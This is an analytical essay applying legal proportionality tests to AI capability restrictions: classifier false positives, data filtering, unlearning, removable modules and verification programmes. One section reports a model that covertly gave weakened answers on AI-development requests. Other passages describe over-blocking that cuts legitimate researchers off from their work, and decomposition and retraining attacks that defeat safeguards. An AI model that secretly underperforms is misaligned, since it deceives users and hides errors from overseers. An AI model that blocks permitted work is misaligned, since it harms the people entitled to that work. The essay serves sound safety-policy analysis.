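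The rate of wrongful blocks also depends on whether it is counted per request or per session. If a classifier blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests at random, a session of 20 such requests has about a 2% chance of containing at least one block. A developer could truthfully publish either number. Blocks probably cluster in the sessions of people who work on topics close to the one the classifier targets, so fewer sessions would be affected, but each would contain more blocks.

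A classifier that stops 95% of harmful requests gives an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If one answer is enough to do damage, the assessor should measure how often determined attackers fail across all their attempts. An attacker who needs ten different answers and can't retry would succeed much less often than one who needs a single answer.

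The definition of "blocked" can change the result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the material that AI systems exchange with outside tools. Under one method of converting the system's decisions into "blocked" and "allowed", a test run had a catch rate of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%. Under another, the same run had a catch rate of 0.80% and a false-positive rate of 1.51%. Neither pair of figures shows that the system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer.

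Falling back to a weaker model creates the same ambiguity, because a developer could leave a request out of its count of false positives if the weaker model answered it, even if the answer was useless. The assessor should count these requests separately and estimate how much of their value the weaker model preserved.

### A low average and a blocked profession

The overall false-positive rate is an average across groups of users, weighted by how many legitimate requests each group sends. If a group sends a share *w* of those requests, the overall rate guarantees only this:

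group's false-positive rate ≤ *f* / *w*

With *f* = 0.1%, the classifier could block every request from a group that sends less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic, and readers could not tell from the published rate.

Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million requests in the original example are legitimate ones from virologists, and the classifier blocks 9,500 of these but only 500 legitimate requests from everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but virologists lose 95% of their requests, compared with about 0.005% for other users. The loss falls on a few people, much as three addresses accounted for nearly all the innocent sites blocked in Pennsylvania.

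Virologists may also lose more from each blocked question. If a blocked question costs a virologist $200 in delayed work and other users still lose $5, the filter's break-even figure rises from $526 to about $20,000. A developer that used the average cost to ordinary users would miss this. It can check for the problem without knowing each user's profession by measuring false positives by topic and asking people in the affected fields to write test questions based on their daily work.

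Courts can protect a small group from a restriction that is acceptable overall. In *Hansen*, the Court refused to strike down the whole statute but left later defendants free to argue that it was unconstitutional as applied to them. An assessor can likewise repeat the calculation for one field. Suppose half of the 100 harmful requests concern virology, and the filter stops 48 of them, along with 47 on other subjects. Outside virology, it blocks about 11 legitimate requests for each harmful one, and each harmful request stopped would have to avert about $53 of expected harm to break even. Within virology, the ratio is 198 to 1, and at $200 per wrongful block the break-even figure is about $39,600. The developer could easily justify the filter for most of its users but have no adequate case for applying it to virologists.

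## Comparing less restrictive alternatives

A filter that blocks most of a virologist's requests may still be justified if no less restrictive measure would prevent the same danger, so the assessor has to compare the filter with its alternatives. American courts have compared alternatives in this way in disputes over cable television, online pornography and protests outside clinics.

### How courts compare alternatives

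*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned scrambled pornographic channels whose pictures or sound sometimes leaked into homes that had not subscribed. A federal law required cable operators to scramble these channels completely or show them only at night, when few children would be watching. Complete scrambling was expensive, so most operators dropped the channels for two-thirds of the day, even for adults who had paid for them. The same law let any household ask its operator to block a channel for free. The government argued that this blocking had failed because fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for it. The Supreme Court responded that requests might be rare because few homes had the problem or few people knew about the offer. The government had not proved that well-advertised blocking would be ineffective, so the law failed strict scrutiny.

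In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court compared a criminal law with filtering software that parents could install at home. The law punished commercial websites that posted sexual material harmful to minors without checking visitors' ages. Filters spared adults those checks and could also block foreign sites, which one witness estimated supplied 40% of such material. The Court kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that filters already existed when Congress acted, so the Court should have compared filters alone with filters plus the law. He reasoned that leaving things as they are is always less restrictive than a new rule.

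*McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) shows that alternatives matter under intermediate scrutiny too. Massachusetts had made it a crime for most people to stand within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. Eleanor McCullen, who tried to talk quietly with women on their way in, challenged the law, and all nine justices agreed that it was invalid. The state could have prosecuted people who blocked the doors or sought court orders against particular offenders. It said it had tried other laws but could not name one prosecution under them in at least 17 years. The state had to show that it had seriously tried less intrusive tools and that they would fail, not just that a 35-foot line was easier to police.

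These cases suggest three rules for judging a capability removal, although no court has applied them to an AI model:

- The developer must name the alternatives, including measures that rivals use and any that a critic proposes with some evidence.
- The assessor must compare them at equal effectiveness, since a gentler measure that leaves more of the danger in place doesn't achieve the same purpose.
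- At the two higher levels of scrutiny, whoever imposes the restriction must prove that the alternatives fall short.

At the strict level, a restriction fails if any equally effective measure would remove less legitimate capability, while at the intermediate level it fails only if such a measure would remove substantially less.

### Broad and narrow data filters

A developer that filters training data can often choose a narrower filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether filtering could keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their broad filter deleted every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. On a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to remove, but these made up only 44% of the documents it flagged. A narrower version passed flagged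 documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless.

Without filtering, the models averaged 39.7% on two tests of hazardous biology. The broad filter lowered this to 29.9%, and using the narrower one for the last stage of training lowered it to 30.4%. In that stage, the broad filter deleted 9.4% of documents and the narrower one 5.0%. MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the broad filter but only to 44.8% with the narrower one. A developer would struggle to defend deleting nearly twice as many documents to lower the hazardous biology score by another half point. But these averages don't measure how much general virology each model kept.

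Anthropic's experiments show why the comparison should use trained models rather than the accuracy of the filters. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built several classifiers to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a synthetic test did badly as a second check on real training data, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained without filtering. Their best filter lowered the hazard score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the measurable knowledge, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. More aggressive settings mainly reduced the model's performance in chemistry and biology.

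Filters can also remove units smaller than documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to preserve. They varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, which let them compare filters that reduced medical capability equally. Token filtering consistently did less damage to biology than document filtering. An assessor should ask for results across a range of settings, because two filters tested at one setting each will rarely be equally effective.

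Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from existing studies that filtering out whole scientific fields can produce durable safeguards, while filtering out niche topics has worked less well. A legal test that favours small restrictions could therefore push developers towards less effective filters. Requiring alternatives to be equally effective prevents this, but only if someone measures how much the narrow filter reduces the danger.

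### Suppression during and after training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared unlearning after training with two alternatives, filtering and their own method, which suppresses a subject throughout training. Their method removes medical documents from the training data, then periodically uses some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The first two columns of figures give the rise in prediction error on exam questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to restore the model's predictions of medical articles to the unfiltered model's level.

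| Method | Error on medicine (target) | Error on biology (neighbour) | Text needed to undo it, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training does better than token filtering in every column because it removes more medicine and less biology, and is harder to undo. Document filtering removes the least biology, but it also removes far less medicine, so it is not an equally effective alternative. Without the medicine column, the table would seem to contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering is gentler than document filtering.

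The ranking also depends on model size. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, suppression during training damaged biology capability more than any other method did. A developer therefore can't assume that an alternative will succeed or fail in a large model just because it did in a small trial.

Durability figures are hard to compare across studies. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, 100,000 tokens of medical text were enough to undo document filtering, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still resisted after about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. The studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery, so the assessor should test every alternative with the same attack.

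### Isolating knowledge in a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines it to weights that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called selective gradient masking. Training normally adjusts all of a model's weights after each batch of text. With masking, text on the dangerous subject adjusts only a small reserved set. For some of the other text, the developer switches the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

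The researchers tried to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter that deleted biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model retained less biology than either filtered model. It kept more of the adjacent subjects than the strictly filtered model, but less than the weakly filtered one. On these results, the strict filter therefore fails the comparison, although masking made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of further training after either masking or strict filtering, and 50 steps after unlearning with RMU.

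*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. For each sensitive subject, its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a module, which is a small group of extra neurons, to every layer of the model. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the module after training removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run yields 16 (2⁴) configurations, whereas a developer using filters would have to train 16 models.

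Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model does as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. They ran three experiments:

- The first used a model with 26 million parameters and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Topics that the researchers kept averaged 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. When they removed stories about deadlines, that topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.
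- The second used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering on both kept and removed subjects. Further training on about half a million tokens restored little of what GRAM had removed, but it reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method called MaxEnt.
- The third compared seven sizes of model, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects.

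One test in the second experiment hid the labels on half of the data, which matters in practice because developers rarely manage to label all their dangerous text. Scores on the removed subjects were 0.85 with filtering and only 0.60 with GRAM. The filter had let the unlabelled text into training, whereas GRAM seems to have steered much of what the model learned from it into the right modules.

These results have limits. The comparison with an ordinary model is relative, and Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models still do better on the removed subjects than smaller ones. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and the virology result for GRAM at 5 billion parameters was out of line with the rest. All the scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help with a laboratory task, and nobody yet knows how well the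 separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Modules also can't separate dangerous knowledge from legitimate knowledge if the two are too entangled. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Gentler controls on a hosted model

A company that runs the model on its own computers has more options because it can decide what to allow for each request. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the security principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access a task requires. The researchers rebuild a model's internal calculations as an ordered series of components, and the operator chooses how many of them a request may use. Allowing fewer components reduces what the model can compute, and allowing all of them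 restores the original model. The researchers report that suppressing chosen abilities does limited damage to others. But the system has to decide how many components to allow from signals such as the wording of the request, so an attacker who could fool a classifier might also get access to the full model.

A classifier, even one with fallback, blocks some legitimate requests, and partial answers can reduce this loss. A vaccine maker who asks why cells are yielding too little virus could get an explanation of the usual causes and how to investigate them, without exact conditions for a dangerous strain. OpenAI calls such answers safe completions and began training its models to give them with GPT-5 in 2025. However, an attacker could collect the missing details through a series of innocent-looking questions, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. The assessor should therefore test whether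 many partial answers add up to the full one.

Verified access would give the vaccine maker the exact conditions as well. If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users are no worse off. Wybitul estimates that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. The proposal is untested, and that small percentage would include most of a virologist's work. But the virologist would have to pass the check only once, whereas a classifier can block them every day.

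Verified access could even reduce the effects of a data filter on legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Attackers who have the right documents could exploit this, but a company could also use it to help trusted researchers by giving them a version of the model connected to a restricted library.

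### A worked comparison

The following scores are invented. The hazard score is the percentage of dangerous test tasks that a determined attacker completes with the model's help, and the same attacker is used to test every measure. The other score is the percentage of harmless questions on neighbouring subjects that the model answers correctly, counting a blocked question as a failure.

| Measure | Remaining hazard | Retained neighbouring knowledge |
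|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 64 | 68 |
| Broad filter | 27 | 48 |
| Removable module | 28 | 61 |
| Classifier | 30 | 66 |

Suppose the developer has chosen the broad filter, and the assessor decided before seeing the scores to treat hazard scores within 2 points of each other as equal. The module is 1 point worse than the filter on hazard and keeps 13 more points of neighbouring knowledge, so the filter fails the test. The classifier keeps 18 more points than the filter, but the developer may reject it because it is 3 points worse on hazard, which is outside the margin.

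The verdict depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Measures that count as equally effective | Result for the broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | None | Passes |
| 1 or 2 points | Module | Fails, because the module is less restrictive |
| 3 points or more | Module and classifier | Fails, and the classifier is the least restrictive |

With no tolerance, almost any extreme restriction would pass, because the harshest measure will often be slightly more effective. A critic could use a large tolerance to force the developer to accept real danger. Even if the filter passes with a tolerance of zero, the last step of *Oakes* is still to decide whether removing 1 more point of hazard justifies losing 13 points of neighbouring knowledge.

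A tolerance can also let the hazard rise step by step. If the developer switches to the module, a critic could use the same rule to justify switching again to the classifier, even though it had just lost to the broad filter, because it is only 2 points worse than the module and keeps 5 more points of knowledge. To prevent this, the assessor should turn the tolerance into a fixed ceiling, here 29, and choose the least restrictive measure that stays below it.

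The purpose statement helps set that ceiling. If a wrongdoer using existing tools would already score 30, all three measures remove the model's entire uplift, and the classifier is the best choice at any tolerance. If existing tools would score only 20, the classifier leaves 10 points of uplift and the broad filter leaves 7. That difference might matter a great deal if the harm is a pandemic, but very little if it is a minor fraud.

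The test must also be precise enough to detect a difference in effectiveness between the measures. If each measure were tested on its own random set of 1,000 questions, the scores of two equally effective measures could easily differ by almost 4 points by chance. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 3,900 questions per measure, or fewer if both were tested on the same questions. Since the developer has the burden of proof, it shouldn't be able to reject an alternative over a difference that could be due to chance.

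Justice Breyer's objection in *Ashcroft* applies when the developer already uses one of the alternatives. Suppose the classifier is already running and the developer wants to add the broad filter, which would lower the hazard from 30 to 27. The classifier alone can't count as equally effective, because adding the filter reduces the hazard further. The developer should instead justify removing at least 18 points of neighbouring knowledge to reduce the hazard by 3 points. Adding the module would reduce the hazard by at least 2 points and remove about 5 points of knowledge, which is much easier to defend.

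### When an alternative is available

A less restrictive method that exists only in a research paper isn't grounds for rejecting a restriction that a developer needs today. But developers would have a reason not to try new methods if they could dismiss every method they hadn't tried. *McCullen* suggests a middle position. The Court asked whether the state had seriously used the tools it had and whether it had considered methods that worked elsewhere.

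By analogy, an alternative is available if someone has shown that it works on a comparable model and the developer can afford it and put it in place before the feared harm is likely. GRAM doesn't yet meet this standard for the largest models, because nobody has published a test above 5 billion parameters. It also can't be applied to a model that has already finished training, because the modules have to be there from the start. A developer that discovers a danger in its current model can therefore reject GRAM for now, but for its next model it should have to run a trial or explain why one would be pointless.

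Adding a classifier is easier than deleting knowledge from a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) observes that developers rely more on measures applied after deployment because they can implement and assess these measures more reliably. A company that deletes knowledge from a model it hosts should therefore expect to explain why a classifier would not have been enough.

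Developers can reject some alternatives as too expensive, but fewer than they might like. O'Brien and colleagues' filters added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and Shilov and colleagues' masking added 5% to 6%. In Roland and colleagues' comparison, GRAM produced five configurations from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. Anthropic considers the cost of training separate large models for different users prohibitive. Under *McCullen*, a developer can't reject an alternative just because its own choice is easier, so a few per cent of extra computing would be a weak reason for taking a field of knowledge away from thousands of researchers. An expense that would stop the developer from releasing the model at all would be a stronger reason, because users would then get none of the model's capabilities.

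Whether a developer can afford a less restrictive alternative also depends on its size. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, sees cost and time as barriers for most academic and nonprofit groups but thinks large AI companies could do such work.

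The time needed to build a less restrictive alternative can justify a temporary restriction. If training a model with removable modules takes six months and the danger exists now, the developer may need a broad classifier in the meantime. The developer's case for the classifier weakens if six months pass and it hasn't started the training.

### What open-weight release rules out

Publishing a model's weights removes many of these alternatives, because they work only while the developer controls the model. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer also can't monitor how people use the copies. In the worked example, the hazard score would return to 64 as soon as a user disabled the classifier. Someone who downloaded a least-privilege model could choose the full setting, and nobody could check users' credentials because no company would be handling their requests. Users could also retrain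 a model that gives partial answers to give full ones.

The remaining options change the model before release: filtering, suppression, unlearning, or deleting a module. Unlearning is the weakest because further training easily reverses it. On the invented scores, the module would still rule out the broad filter, but only if both scores hold up when someone retrains the model. The published evidence on retraining favours filtering. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against about half a million tokens of further training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood some 600 times as much. Until someone tests a removable module against that much training, the developer of an open model can reasonably argue for the broader filter.

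That argument is weaker against attackers who have the relevant documents. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it passages containing the answers. If the attackers of concern could do both, a broad filter would deprive researchers of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects and provide much less protection than its hazard score indicates.

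The comparison should also include the developer's decision to publish the model's weights. A company can't call a broad filter unavoidable if it could have hosted the model behind a classifier and kept nearly all the neighbouring knowledge. But hosting also blocks some legitimate uses. Hospitals may need to run a model on private records without sending them to a company, and independent researchers need the weights to study how a model works. A removable module could reduce this conflict, because the developer could publish the model without its virology module and host the complete version for vetted laboratories.

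## Providing exemptions, notice, appeal and expiry

A developer that publishes a reduced model and reserves the complete one for vetted laboratories has granted those laboratories an exemption. Exemptions matter most when no milder measure works as well, because the restriction then stays broad and the people it burdens by mistake need a way around it. Courts have upheld a crude filter because it came with a way around it, and have struck down a licensing system partly because it lacked a quick way around.

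### Library filters and film censors

In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that denied federal internet subsidies to public libraries unless they installed filters against obscene images. The filters also blocked many harmless pages. A district court had struck the law down, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, relied on how easily an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn the filter off. The government's lawyer had told the Court that patrons would not have to explain their requests. Justice Kennedy agreed with the result on the understanding that librarians would act without significant delay, and left open individual challenges if they didn't. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that patrons rarely know what a filter has blocked, so they can't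 tell whether to ask for access.

The case suggests that an exemption can make a broad filter acceptable if people can get it quickly, on request and without justifying themselves. An AI developer has to ask for a justification for weapons-related work, since otherwise a wrongdoer could get the exemption just by asking. It therefore has to offset that extra burden by deciding quickly, using clear criteria and letting people contest a refusal.

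In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Ronald Freedman, who had shown a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have licensed the film, but the Court objected to how the system treated films that were refused. The exhibitor had to start a court case and prove that the film was lawful, and could not show it in the meantime, however long the case took. The Court required the censor to license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and to bear the burden of proof there. It also required a prompt ruling.

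The law requires these safeguards when a government makes speech depend on prior approval of its content. A permit rule that applies regardless of content needs only clear standards and effective review in court. Removing a capability restricts a model by subject, so the film licensing rule is the closer model for it. By analogy, a developer should answer an applicant by a fixed date, justify any refusal, and let someone other than the original decision-maker review it.

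### Copyright locks and upload filters

American copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on films, books and software, even for uses that copyright itself allows. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress exempts groups of users whom the ban would harm, such as people repairing their own devices. Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, challenged this system in a federal appeals court and lost. Judge Pillard (2024), in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, writes that Congress intended the exemptions as a "fail-safe" for legitimate uses.

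The ruling only modestly supports the idea that exemptions can save a law that would otherwise restrict too much. The court upheld the law mainly because breaking a lock is conduct, like trespass, and much of what the law forbids involves no expression. But Pillard identified two advantages of the exemptions. They cover everyone in a group, including people who never applied, and users know in advance what is allowed. Someone who relies on copyright's general "fair use" defence may have to wait for a trial to find out.

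Green's own experience shows the harm a slow timetable can do. He asked for an exemption in 2015 but considered the one he got too narrow, and he said that fear of liability had kept him from investigating some devices. The Librarian granted his request in the next cycle, in 2018. The exemptions also don't extend to the separate ban on supplying lock-breaking tools, so a person may be allowed to break a lock even though nobody is allowed to sell them the tools to do it.

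AI safety measures could follow copyright law in exempting whole groups and reviewing the exemptions on a schedule. But copyright law permanently bans breaking digital locks and requires exemptions to be renewed. For AI, the restriction should expire unless renewed, because the danger from a capability depends on what other tools can do.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU Court of Justice limited how far a complaints procedure can make up for an inaccurate upload filter. The case concerned an EU directive that makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. In practice this often means automatic filters, and Poland argued that they would block lawful quotation and parody. The Court upheld the directive, but held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from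 unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. It treated the directive's complaints procedure, which includes human review, as an additional safeguard for the mistakes that remain.

Some arithmetic supports the Court's approach. The illustrative classifier that blocks 10,000 legitimate requests in 10 million would generate 1,000 appeals if users appealed one block in ten. At ten minutes each, the appeals would take about 167 hours to review. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 9,000 legitimate requests would stay blocked.

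Verified access works better than appeals when a filter is crude, because one check covers all of a person's later requests. If 200 virologists sent the 9,500 blocked virology requests in that example, 200 identity checks could replace thousands of appeals. If the developer has removed the knowledge from the model, an exemption requires a second version that retains it.

### What the verification programmes unlock

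Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers three tiers of access to models with looser cybersecurity safeguards, under terms updated in October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, now called Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant to unlock | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Two days |
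| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI, Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | No fixed time |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, specialised cyber models | No fixed time |

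The Red Team tier permits work that Anthropic's July list of cyber uses classed as high-risk and blocked for everyone. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. Work for clients needs a separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. This resembles the gap in the copyright exemptions, since a security firm may use the capability itself but not build it into such a product.

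An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The terms do not describe an appeal to a second reviewer. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier receives it while the company considers the rest of the application.

Individuals get less from OpenAI's programme than the table suggests. OpenAI says Blue membership reduces refusals on several older models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Some people whose verification fails can try again, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Members can contact support when the system blocks a clearly defensive request, so OpenAI may give a blocked request more consideration than a rejected application.

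Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, the same model as Claude Fable but with safeguards adjusted for research and development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the company had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can now apply, but the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still lists eligibility details for dual-use biology access as forthcoming. An assessor can't credit a developer with an exemption until applicants can find out who qualifies.

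### People who can't qualify

An independent researcher can join the lowest tier of either cybersecurity programme but can't apply for the tiers that cover exploit development. OpenAI also excludes anyone under 18. Its biology programme requires applicants to have a verifiable organisational affiliation and the authority to apply for the organisation or its users. A university could obtain access for a doctoral student, but a virologist between jobs would have nobody to apply for them.

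*Know Your Scientist* (2026) defends relying on institutions such as universities and companies because they already vet researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews, so developers would not have to build a new bureaucracy. It also proposes monitoring users' behaviour, because an identity check alone can't detect gradual misuse. Institutional vetting is reasonable for most biologists, but people outside institutions need another route. A developer could let a professional society or a national cybersecurity agency vouch for them.

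People in poorer countries face further obstacles. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which costs a student in Malawi as much as a bank in London, and the programme isn't available in every region. In a forum thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a lifelong resident of Estonia described buying a €94 key on top of a $100 plan, after which the identity check rejected every photograph of an official residence permit. Forum complaints can't show how common such failures are, but they do show how little an applicant can do who isn't told why they were rejected. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI's support staff told a security researcher that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals, though the company now permits some retries.

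Few applications don't prove that few people need an exemption. As in *Playboy*, many may not know about the offer.

### What verification costs

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Programme members must normally let the company retain their data, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* reports that Daybreak applicants must also share extended personal information. A researcher investigating a government's spyware may have good reason to avoid creating a record that links their legal name to their questions about it. Organisations exempt from Anthropic's retention rules can avoid part of this risk, but independent researchers usually can't.

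Delay also harms legitimate users. A company under attack can't wait two days for approval, so it has to apply before it needs access. For other users, the harm depends on how long the restriction stays useful. If open models will match a restricted cyber ability in four months, a two-week review uses up about 12% of the time defenders have to prepare.

The assessor can combine eligibility and delay in one estimate, which is a proposal with no basis in case law. Let *q* be the share of wrongly blocked requests that come from users who eventually get approval, *d* the wait, and *T* how long the restriction lasts:

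share of the loss that remains = 1 − *q*(1 − *d*/*T*)

The formula assumes that everyone applies on the first day, sends requests at a steady rate, and has no legitimate requests blocked after approval. For a restriction lasting 120 days, it gives these results:

| Share of requests from users who get approval | Two-day wait | Two-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41% | 47% |
| 95% | 7% | 16% |

Widening eligibility therefore reduces the loss far more than speeding up the review, although speed matters more to anyone handling an emergency. In the earlier virology example, stopping each harmful request had to avert about $39,600 of expected harm. That figure falls to about $18,600 with 60% coverage and a two-week wait, and to about $2,600 with 95% coverage and a two-day wait. These figures are also based on the assumption that no wrongdoer gets verified or steals a member's account, which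 the developer should test.

### The limits that users could not see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model openly passed blocked questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that for some requests about advanced AI development, such as help with infrastructure for training large models, Fable could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the practice in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a safety report, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

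AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. About a day after the release, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make these limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. On current Fable models, requests for a narrow set of AI development tasks visibly fall back to a less capable model.

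The paragraph in the system card let critics read about the policy and attack it, and they got it changed. But a user who received a weak answer could not appeal, because they had no way to know whether the policy had caused it. Even someone who had read the system card could only suspect that a particular answer was one of the 0.03%.

Weakening answers without telling users also hides false positives from the developer. Users can report a wrongful block when they see one, but if they get a poor answer they are more likely to blame the model or their own question, so the developer may mistake a lack of complaints for accuracy. The 0.03% figure is the share of requests affected, or 3,000 in every 10 million, and doesn't show how many of those requests were legitimate.

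A hidden limit can also do more damage per request than an open refusal. An engineer who is refused can switch to another tool immediately, but one who trusts a weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Laura Blain similarly lost days in the Pennsylvania case because nobody had told her about the block. Researchers who test models may mistake the safeguard's effect for the model's ability and publish the result.

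A developer can tell users that it has blocked a request without revealing exactly what triggered the block. A serious argument for secretly weakening the answer instead is that a visible block prompts an attacker to reword the request, while a weakened answer may waste the attacker's time. But a capable attacker can test the answer or compare it with another model's, and will know to do so once the developer has disclosed the policy.

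### Minimum terms

The following terms are a proposal by analogy. At the lightest level of scrutiny, the first two are enough. At the intermediate and strict levels, all five apply:

- The user sees a notice when the block happens, even if a weaker model answers. Software that calls the model directly receives the same information in a form it can process.
- The notice gives a reason, including the restricted category and whether the user's message or something else the model read, such as a file, caused the block.
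- The user can appeal to a person who took no part in the first decision and has the power to reverse it.
- The developer answers within two working days for a blocked request and two weeks for an application to a verification programme.
- The restriction lapses on a stated date unless the developer renews it on fresh evidence.

Fable's current notices in Anthropic's own apps meet the first term. The second matters because Fable's classifiers also examine files, search results and stored memory, so text the user did not write can trigger a block. The apps' "Send feedback" button does not meet the third because it gives users no right to a decision. Users who win an appeal should also receive any refund due, since Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology and AI development classifiers block before the model answers. The company says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks and that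 false positives are rarest in these categories, but users who are wrongly blocked are still charged.

Attackers could use appeals to learn where the boundaries are. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting appeals per account and disclosing only the category of each block. It can also decide similar appeals together and publish the result as a general exemption, as the Librarian of Congress does, so other users in the same position don't have to appeal.

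When the developer misses a deadline, *Freedman* would suggest favoring the applicant, but automatic approval could give a dangerous capability to someone nobody has checked. A safer default is to grant any lower tier the applicant already qualifies for and send the overdue case to an outside reviewer. The developer should also publish how many cases are late, because a deadline it regularly misses gives applicants little protection.

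How long a restriction lasts should depend on how quickly the evidence for it changes. A cyber restriction based on uplift over open models could last four months, matching the schedule given earlier for repeating that comparison. A restriction on biological weapons could last a year if its evidence changes more slowly. To renew either restriction, the developer must show with current evidence that the model still provides uplift, report the legitimate requests blocked since the last review, and explain why no newly available alternative would do less damage.

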